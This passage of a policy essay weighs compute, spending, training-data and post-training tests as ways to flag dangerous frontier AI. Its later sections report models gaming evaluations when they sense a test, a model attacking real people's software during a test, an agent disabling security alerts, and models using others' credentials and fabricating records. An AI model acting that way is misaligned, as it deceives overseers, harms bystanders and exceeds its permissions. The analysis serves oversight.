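| 55% | 2.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Adding five percentage points to s hardly changes the pace of research in the middle of the range but doubles it near the top, so a regulator who waits for a dramatic acceleration may have very little time left to act. The formula also suggests that agent hours are a bad way to measure s, because a share of 85% would mean research at nearly seven times its old pace, and OpenAI has not reported anything like that.

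The formula leaves out chips, though, and a company needs chips to run experiments no matter how many agents it has to design them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace research compute. Their estimates suggested that labour can replace compute under one model, but that the two have to grow together under the other. If labour can replace compute, many AI agents doing research could speed up progress without more chips, and the share of research done by AI is the measure to watch. If it can't, the compute given to research determines how fast progress can go, and that is much easier to measure.

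### Proposals in Congress and California

Revenue is the simplest test to write into a law. California's SB 53 includes a revenue test, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft bill from a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives defined large developers by yearly revenue above $500 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, combines revenue with spending. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as referred to committee.

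The bill uses compute to define a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill's heavier duties depend on the developer's size over the previous 36 months.

| Category | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly outside audit |
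| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also, assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, said in a statement from Representative Obernolte's office that tying coverage to research investment spares smaller innovators. The bill's spending test is looser than Ball and Ramakrishnan's, since $1 billion over three years is about $333 million a year.

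The bill's other conditions considerably narrow which developers it covers. A company has to meet both financial tests, so one that spends $5 billion on research and sells nothing is not a "large" developer. A large developer must also have started a training run above 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan is right that a company can stay at the frontier without such a run, no amount of spending would bring that company under the bill. The bill also gives no notice before a developer's first run above the threshold, though it works better for later models because it already covers the developer by then.

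Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. The office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill's co-sponsor, describes this power as a way to keep the law aimed at developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. But a lower compute threshold may be needed as methods become more efficient, and only Congress could lower it.

California is considering oversight of AI research itself. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which was advised by four outside experts. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says they include transparency about automated AI research and a power to cap AI systems' work on their own successors. Under the transparency recommendation, developers would have to report how much computing they use to automate AI development,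 according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Under the plan described in Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, quarterly reports would show how a company divides its compute. The state could then cap the fraction that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, warns that companies will relabel their work unless the law defines AI research carefully. He also notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed several of the recommendations but did not mention the cap. None of this is law, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

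Capping research's share of compute has its own weakness, because total compute can grow. Suppose a cap forced a company to cut research from 66% of its compute to 20%, while its total compute grew 3.8-fold, as Anthropic's compute bill did in a year. The company would still have about 15% more research compute than before. A regulator who wants to slow research would have to limit the amount of research compute as well as its share.

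### Auditing research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an outsider could check such reports. The company logs every job on its chips, recording who ran it, when and on which chips, along with details such as the model, the data and any further jobs it started. It then converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand. Every two weeks it publishes the totals, and an outside auditor verifies them.

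In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not holding back, 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% to customers, 4% to other research, and 4% to monitoring for misuse, while 7% sits idle. The remaining 2% serves customers whose conversations the company later uses for training. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also helps safety. They admit the boundary is hard to draw.

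Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company says are not capabilities research, chosen in proportion to the compute they use. If a fraction f of that compute is mislabelled, the chance that the sample includes at least one such project is

1 − (1 − f)³⁰.

This comes to 96% if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled and 45% if a fiftieth is. Even small-scale cheating would probably appear in some sample within a few months, but it could go unrecognised because the company writes the descriptions.

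Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry particularly about research on chips missing from the logs and capabilities work labeled as something else, since a company can gradually begin either without anyone clearly lying. They argue that with further checks, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat.

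If that means 6% of all compute, it is accurate enough to distinguish a company that spends 64% on capabilities research from one that spends 20%. It would not reveal an individual training run, because 6% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 is about $540 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, that is enough for seven runs at the American threshold.

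### Small groups, harmless giants and accounts

Ball and Ramakrishnan are troubled most by the objection that a small group may build something dangerous cheaply. They concede that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, rules that cover only large developers would not be enough. The California Legislature similarly found in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day need further laws.

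Falling costs make this more likely. If, as before, better methods triple the value of each operation every year and the price of compute halves every two years, a system that needs $1 billion of compute today would need about $56 million of it in two years. A fixed spending threshold would catch the first company to build such a system and miss most of those that followed. It would still give regulators some warning, because the biggest spenders usually reach a new ability first and regulators can learn from them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use that time to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. They doubt that strict controls on who may possess powerful models would work for long without close international cooperation, and they see such controls as a serious risk to personal liberty.

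A state-backed laboratory poses a different problem because it may spend billions without selling anything or publishing accounts. Foreign governments might notice its chip purchases, but they could not audit its research.

Unnecessarily covering rich companies that build harmless systems is a smaller worry. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition covers only research on general-purpose AI, so it would exclude a bank with a large fraud-detection budget. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier, all of which can afford to file reports.

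Companies can also arrange their accounts to avoid the threshold, for example by dividing research among several subsidiaries that each stay below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat commonly controlled companies as one in banking and labour law, and that this would be easy to notice with so few companies at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act adds up the spending of a developer and its affiliates, regardless of whether they book a cost as an expense or spread it over several years. However, the bill defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly.

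Even accurately reported spending can be a misleading measure of research capacity. A company that designs its own chips may pay less for the same amount of computing than one that rents them, so two developers with equal research capacity could fall on opposite sides of a spending threshold.

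## The case for looking at planned data, design and use

Regulators cannot tell from a developer's budget and compute whether its next model will design proteins or answer customers' questions. Some critics of compute thresholds would therefore start with specific causes of severe harm, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid, and ask whether a planned system would enable one of them. On this view, a small model trained on hazardous biological data may deserve more scrutiny than a chatbot trained with a hundred times as much compute.

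*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, compares judging AI by compute to judging electricity by wattage. The danger of a given wattage depends on whether it goes to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Cohere wants regulators to also consider the training data, where people use the model and how many people it may affect. It also matters whether the model is trained to act autonomously, whether it has permission to act on real systems, and whether its weights are released. Developers settle some of these features before training, but they can change others overnight.

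### Hazardous training data

Specialised knowledge comes from a small part of a model's training data, so a developer may be able to keep a model from learning a subject by leaving that part out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch on different versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

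The researchers removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words related to biological threats, about 8% of the total. For the final 50 billion tokens, one version of the filter also used a small classifier to put back flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

They then asked the models questions about harmless knowledge closely related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the models never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

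To test whether the filtered models' lack of knowledge would last, the team fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, across 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those later safeguards, but it did not weaken the effect of filtering.

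305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training tokens, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. Getting the text may be harder, since the data and tests that O'Brien and colleagues borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer correctly when the researchers included the relevant passage in the question, so a search tool can get around the filter.

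Filtering training data has a larger effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, as a safe stand-in, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual tokens, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Within a single subject, the choice of data can therefore outweigh a more than thousandfold difference in compute.

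But a filtered model can catch up with little additional text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that a filtered model with a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. When the model was also trained during pretraining to predict medical text badly, it needed 20 times as many tokens. Predicting text is easier than answering questions about it, which may partly explain why these figures are so far below 305 million.

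The developer chooses the pretraining data before the run, so it is the most settled of the features considered here. But the plan shows only what the model will learn at first. The developer, or anyone else who has the weights, can train it on more data later.

### Biology models and their compute

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, training them with and without viral proteins. Among the unfiltered models, larger ones predicted the effects of mutations better. The filtered models gained only 36% as much from scale on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Even in the largest model, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, using under half a percent of the model's pretraining compute.

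The largest biology models still use only about a hundredth as much compute as frontier general models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), which covers 1,196 models. Reported training compute ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks data limits progress in biology more than compute does. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, probably cost about $1 million to train in 2021, according to Righetti, Lukosiute and Black in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. The public collection of protein structures it learned from had cost about $12 billion to build.

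Regulators who rely on a general compute threshold could wait a long time for biology models to reach it. Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) that the training compute of these models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then more slowly. Righetti and colleagues estimated that it has recently grown by a factor of two to four each year among the leading models. At that pace, a developer now training models with 10²⁴ FLOP would need three to seven years to reach 10²⁶.

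Some of these models are already useful for design. Researchers used Evo 2, a model of DNA, to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes these viruses as the first AI-designed organisms to be validated by experiment. Dangerous human viruses may be harder to design. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that large biology models still predict the effects of viral mutations poorly, and that purpose-built tools do better on specific tasks.

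To use data as a criterion, regulators need a way to grade it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels, based on the abilities the data could give a model. Most biological data belongs at level 0 and needs no restrictions. Level 4 covers data on what makes viruses with pandemic potential more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues present the levels as hypotheses to test. They assume that measurements of viral behavior matter more than genetic sequences alone, but acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences.

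### Autonomy and permission to act

A model trained to use software over many steps can carry out parts of a plan that a chatbot could only describe. Biosecurity researchers used to think chatbots mainly helped novices and biology models mainly helped experts. Righetti and colleagues think agents blur this division because agents can run and modify biology models and help build new ones. In their trial, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to weaken the safeguards of a published biology model in a weekend. The evidence is preliminary because the trial had no control group and the model's improvement on unfamiliar sequences was not statistically significant. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that design mutations, is meant to measure how much risk the specialist tools add.

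A developer usually plans training for autonomy in advance, because it has to build tasks for the model to practise on. But most of this training comes after pretraining, and the developer can add more at any time. Customers can also connect a finished model to their own tools.

Permission to act on real systems affects the risk of accidents and loss of control as well as misuse. A model that only reads a power company's fault reports can mislead an engineer, but the same model could cause a blackout by itself if it had authority to switch off substations. This permission is the least settled feature before development, because a customer can grant or withdraw it in an afternoon, long after release. A training plan helps predict it only if the developer is building the system for a particular job, such as running a grid.

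### Open weights and reach

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards and run it unobserved, and nobody can recall the copies. Among the biology models in Epoch AI's database, about 23% have open weights and only 3.2% have any documented safeguards. A developer that plans to publish weights should take more care over training data, because it cannot rely on access controls afterwards.

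The developer can wait until the day of release to decide whether to publish the model's weights. It can publish a closed model's weights later, or they may be stolen, but it cannot take back weights once they are published. O'Brien and colleagues note that open models tend to trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, so keeping one model's weights closed may only delay wider access to its abilities.

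The expected number of users matters most for accidents. A model that gives disastrous advice once in 10 million conversations will do so about once a day if it has 10 million conversations a day, but only about once in three years if it has 10,000. For deliberate attacks, it matters more whether the few people who want to do harm can get the model. Heim and Koessler would consider combining the number of users with compute to catch the most widely used models. Nobody can count users before release, but a company with an established product can make a reasonable forecast and limit access if demand exceeds it. It can't reliably do either if it releases the model's weights openly.

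### Two plans compared

Suppose a regulator has time to examine only one of two plans. The first is for a biology model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on data that include measurements of how mutations change human viruses. Its developer will publish the weights and expects 5,000 users. The second is for a general model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP to work as an agent, with closed weights and 100 million expected users. A regulator who ranked the plans by compute would choose the general model, which uses 100 times as much. The biology model would have exceeded only the lower threshold that the revoked American order set for biology.

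To rank the plans by harm, the regulator can estimate, for each kind of attack,

extra attacks per year = attempts per year × rise in each attempt's chance of success.

The numbers below are invented to show the method.

| Attack | Attempts per year | Rise from biology model | Rise from general model | Extra attacks, biology model | Extra attacks, general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices make a known pathogen | 20 | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 0.002 | 0.02 |
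| Experts design a worse pathogen | 5 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Hackers attack a power grid | 100 | 0 | 1 point | 0 | 1 |

Some evidence supports the direction of these differences. General models can offer novices a great deal of biological knowledge. In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on biology tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. NTI's finding about purpose-built tools suggests experts may gain more from a specialised model.

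The general model therefore ranks first for novices and for power grids, and the biology model ranks first for experts. The overall ranking depends on how much harm each attack would do. If we leave novices aside and assume that an attack with a worse pathogen does h times as much harm as an attack on a grid, the biology model is the greater risk when 0.025h > 0.005h + 1, or h > 50. A regulator worried mainly about pandemics would probably examine the biology model, while one responsible for electricity would examine the general one. The general model also carries nearly all the risk of loss of control, because only it can act autonomously.

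Changes to either plan can reverse the ranking. If the biology developer left out the viral data and the rise for experts fell to 0.05 points, the general model would rank first in every row. But with open weights, someone else could later train the biology model on that data. If the general model's agents could run the biology model, the regulator would need to examine the two plans together.

### Unplanned abilities and misleading plans

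One objection is that plans change. A regulator can require developers to report changes to their plans, but those reports would not cover what other people do with a model. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database are fine-tuned versions of existing ones, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models. A regulator would have learned little from the plan for an original model about the data that other groups added.

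General models also acquire abilities that nobody planned. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. Permitted data can partly replace the data a developer leaves out. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on experimental results for non-viral proteins alone, and doing so closed 63% of the original gap in predicting viral mutations.

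O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in few documents but not for tendencies such as going along with harmful requests. If so, training data is a better criterion for judging the risk of biological weapons than of loss of control. It is probably a weak criterion for hacking too, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill that developers want their models to have. Even in biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no clear, consistently applied boundaries around the most dangerous abilities, so a regulator has no agreed list of routes to check.

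Developers can also describe their plans misleadingly. Cohere warns that a company could exploit the gap in the revoked order's biology threshold by keeping its share of biological data just low enough. But a small share can be a large amount. If protein sequences made up 2% of a general model's 15 trillion training tokens, that would be 300 billion tokens, nearly as many as the 315 billion on which Maiwald and colleagues trained each of their models. A rule based on the amount of hazardous data would be harder to evade than one based on its share. Declared uses are easier to present misleadingly, because a company can truthfully call a general model a research assistant and later sell it for other work.

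Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a control that depends less on what developers declare. The most hazardous data would stay in secure computing environments. Approved researchers would run their code there, and the weights of models trained on the data could not leave. The data holder would then learn of a planned model when its developer asked for access. But the proposal covers only newly created data, and Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the data relevant to protein models is already public.

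## The case for waiting until the finished model can be tested

Regulators can't tell from a model's budget, compute, loss or training data what the finished model will do. Sceptics therefore want them to wait until a developer has trained the model and then judge it by its test results. Much of the sceptics' argument is in Cohere's policy primer, which compares compute to wattage. The primer draws on a longer 2024 essay by Sara Hooker, then head of the company's research arm, Cohere For AI.

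### Judging the model itself

Thresholds work well in fields where there is good evidence that the measure is closely linked to the harm. Cohere's examples are low birth weight in medicine and the risk of aircraft hitting obstacles near airports. Hooker doubts that compute is linked to harm in this way. One of her examples is that Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

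The two models differ less in compute than in size, because Llama's developer used about 15 trillion training tokens and Falcon's about 3.5 trillion. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so the smaller model performed better with about a fifth of the compute. Ranking models by compute can therefore put them in the wrong order. But both models were below the thresholds for general models, so the example doesn't show that the thresholds missed a dangerous model.

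A test of the finished model detects an improvement whether it came from more compute, cleaner data or reinforcement learning, so the regulator doesn't need to know the source. It can also show what kind of danger to prepare for. In April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic offered the model to selected partners first, so they could strengthen their defences before it became more widely available. The sceptics' method seems to have worked in this case, because the dangerous ability showed up when the trained model was used and the developer still had time to limit access.

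Cohere also worries about false alarms. If large models bring no extra risk, examining them takes regulators and company safety teams away from present problems such as bias and misinformation. Its primer suggests using other measures alongside compute thresholds, including a threshold based on benchmark results. Models in the top few per cent on a regularly updated set of tests would get extra scrutiny, with separate rankings for language, images and other kinds of model. If 200 language models were tested and the cutoff was the top 5%, regulators would examine ten. Like a relative compute threshold, this threshold would stop covering a dangerous model once enough stronger ones appeared.

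### A classified test of hacking ability

The United States adopted a version of the sceptics' approach on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute threshold. It directs several agencies to build classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting White House advisers and the agency that protects civilian networks.

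Developers can ask for this decision while they are still developing a model. If the model qualifies, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help the government choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

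The order's testing scheme is voluntary. The order says that nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release, and it does not specify what should happen if the tests find something alarming. The scheme also covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws.

The government has other ways to act. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Officials had finished the framework in August, but when he was writing in mid-October, the public still could not read it or find out which models it covered.

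Keeping the test questions secret prevents a developer from training a model to do well or badly on them. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the results, and outside checking was the feature that the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues wanted most. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, assess the models before the agencies decide.

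### Which models to test

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that someone has to choose which models to test. Transformer made this point about the cost to start-ups, but error rates matter too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers produce 2,000 models a year, of which ten are dangerous. A test costs $100,000, catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Testing every model would cost $200 million and catch nine dangerous ones, along with about 100 false alarms. If a rough filter first picked out 40 models, eight of them dangerous, testing would cost $4 million and catch about seven, two fewer than before, with one or two false alarms. Whenever dangerous models are rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms unless a filter first removes most of the harmless models.

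The executive order avoids the choice by letting developers come forward voluntarily, but the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has already declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release, though it had worked with the institute before. In the United States, six companies have now agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This may make outside checks more regular among the largest developers, but it will not help a regulator find a dangerous model at a company no one is monitoring.

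### Models that suspect a test

Tests of a finished model are also becoming harder to interpret. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this without acting on it, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure closer to behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

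The effect can go either way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

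OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite when they compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although they mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases and only 5% to 24% of real ones. Their performance depended on what they thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61% of the attempts where they guessed correctly that they should respect warnings. They succeeded in only 23% of those where they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the task, which gave them a reason to ignore the warning.

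The study covered only six models and matched test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, it suggests that a test can badly misstate how often a model misbehaves and yet rank models usefully. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A regulator could use such a test to decide which of two models to worry about more, but not to confirm that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of cases.

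A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a narrower problem for tests of ability, because the model can hide a skill but can't fake one. A model that breaks into a computer during a test can certainly do so, while one that fails may lack the skill or may be holding back, so the test can miss a dangerous model. This helps the American scheme, which tests what a model can do and leaves aside what it tends to do.

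Rare behaviour is hard to find even if the model can't tell it is being tested. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a tester who runs 30,000 tasks has about a 74% chance of never seeing it. OpenAI tries to improve the odds by giving AI auditors a lot of computing power to look for failures. The auditors change the task after each attempt, and they have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones.

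### Harm before release

Waiting for test results is safe only if little can go wrong before they arrive, and some recent incidents happened during testing. Anthropic describes four incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The safeguards used in released models were switched off, as is usual in such tests. In a separate case at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) against real people who had nothing to do with the test.

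*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI case in simulations. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. The case shows that a test can expose strangers to an attack, but not that an unreleased model is more dangerous, because Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 by then.

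Better isolation would probably have prevented these incidents, but the testers would have to build it before they knew what the model could do. They would have to decide how much to spend on it based on the model's expected abilities, which means relying on an early criterion.

Developers also use models internally before release. OpenAI reports that a user told one of its agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover automatic warnings too. A later test may not examine the version used internally. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. If the main worry is that AI will speed up the building of its successor, a test just before release comes after much of the risk.

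### Money already spent

A finished model also changes the developer's incentives. Suppose a training run costs $70 million. The company expects to earn $100 million from the model and to lose $50 million, on average, through accidents and lawsuits. Before training starts, the project has an expected loss of $20 million. But money already spent no longer counts in the decision, so the expected return from continuing rises as training proceeds, reaching a gain of $50 million once the model is finished.

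| Point in the run | Still to spend | Expected gain from going on |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | $70 million | −$20 million |
| One quarter done | $52.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| Half done | $35 million | +$15 million |
| Finished | $0 | +$50 million |

The risk is the same in every row, yet a company that would reject the model at the planning stage would release it once it was finished. A regulator faces similar pressure once customers are waiting. Companies don't always give in to this pressure, as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos shows, but if testing begins only when the model is finished, the evidence arrives just when caution is hardest.

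### Checks during training

One compromise is to test the model at set points while training continues. The developer saves a copy at each point, gives it enough extra training to follow instructions, and tests it for dangerous abilities. If a score exceeds a threshold agreed in advance, the developer pauses until it has the necessary safeguards. In the example above, a company would still abandon the run after a bad result a quarter of the way through, but at the halfway point it would do so only if a rule required it.

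In a related practice, OpenAI tracks warning signs of misaligned behaviour from step to step during reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. The company makes that decision itself, and its account gives no fixed points or scores at which it must stop.

Checks in the second half of pretraining can work quite well for general ability. With the constant that Ho and colleagues estimated for the effect of compute, doubling the compute adds

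0.168 × ln 2 ≈ 0.12 units

to their capability index. That is about two and a half months of progress at the average pace they measured, so a model tested halfway through should not usually be far behind the finished one. But their figure comes from completed models. A half-trained model has not yet had the small final adjustments that lower its loss, so it will look weaker than its compute suggests. Testers should therefore set the line for action some way below the ability they fear.

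Such checks are much less likely to catch abilities that a model gains in post-training or when a customer connects it to new tools. Test awareness is also a problem for these checks. If a developer keeps adjusting the training until the warnings stop, it may have removed the bad behaviour or only taught the model to avoid detection. The checks also come too late to prompt the security that a model's weights need from the start.

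### What an early warning is worth

The two sides disagree mainly about how much harm can occur before the first reliable test, and about what it costs to flag a system early. The example of 100 plans in the opening section, where a regulator flagged 20 and seven were dangerous, shows how these fit together. If each flag costs the developer an amount F, early scrutiny is worthwhile when the harm it prevents per dangerous system is greater than

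20F / 7 ≈ 2.9F.

If each flag leads to $1 million of extra security and paperwork, early scrutiny breaks even by preventing about $2.9 million of harm for each dangerous system it catches. A single serious theft or escape could do far more damage. If each flag instead leads to a delay that costs the developer $100 million, the break-even figure rises to about $286 million, and the sceptics have a strong case for waiting unless large harm before release is fairly likely.

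## Does training compute still pick out the most dangerous systems?

Heim and Koessler accepted in 2024 that compute would become a worse filter if large training runs stopped producing the most capable models. As of late 2026, there is good evidence on both sides of whether this has happened, and the answer depends on which models one compares.

Across the whole range of models, training compute still works well for picking out the most dangerous systems. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that about two thirds of past progress came from larger training runs and one third from better algorithms, although the two grew together and are hard to separate.

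A current correlation between compute and a capability index would need the training compute of the leading models, which companies usually keep secret. The estimates by Ho and colleagues allow a rough substitute. In their model, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. Suppose that models released at the same time also differ because of their methods, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.25 units, or about ten months of progress in methods. If the models' compute is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10²¹ and 10²⁶ FLOP, compute contributes a standard deviation of 0.56 units, and the correlation is

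r = 0.56 / √(0.56² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.91.

If methods differ twice as much, the correlation falls to about 0.75. The 0.25 is an assumption, but even at 0.75, compute would be useful for separating strong models from weak ones.

Leading companies also still use enormous amounts of compute in total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure of $70 million, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost less than 1% of that quarter's spending. A regulator would find it much easier to notice a company that spends this much than to notice one of its training runs.

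### What McCandlish disclosed

Sam McCandlish's statement of 4 December 2026 is the strongest evidence against compute thresholds so far. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability. Some were trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家. McCandlish thinks that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms and that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

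Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips reached 40% of their rated speed, the run used about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On that estimate, some frontier models of 2026 used less than four times as much compute as GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. Had the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year from GPT-4, they would have reached about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2026. Outsiders probably overestimated Anthropic's compute because they expected that growth to continue.

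McCandlish did not name the models, give their exact compute or say how many he meant by "most". He also did not say whether they include the newest and strongest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. His statement covers only released models, and Anthropic has stronger ones that it has not released.

It is also unclear what he counted. If he left out reinforcement learning, some of the models may exceed 10²⁶ under California's rules, which include it. If a model learned from a larger one, its own training run accounts for only part of the compute behind it. The disclosure shows that a developer can release a frontier model without a very large final run, but the developer may still need a very large run elsewhere in the company.

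There is some reason to believe Anthropic. Since June, it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers' models, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thinks its training is more efficient. He also concedes that publishing the information is a competitive disadvantage.

### The Hugging Face incident

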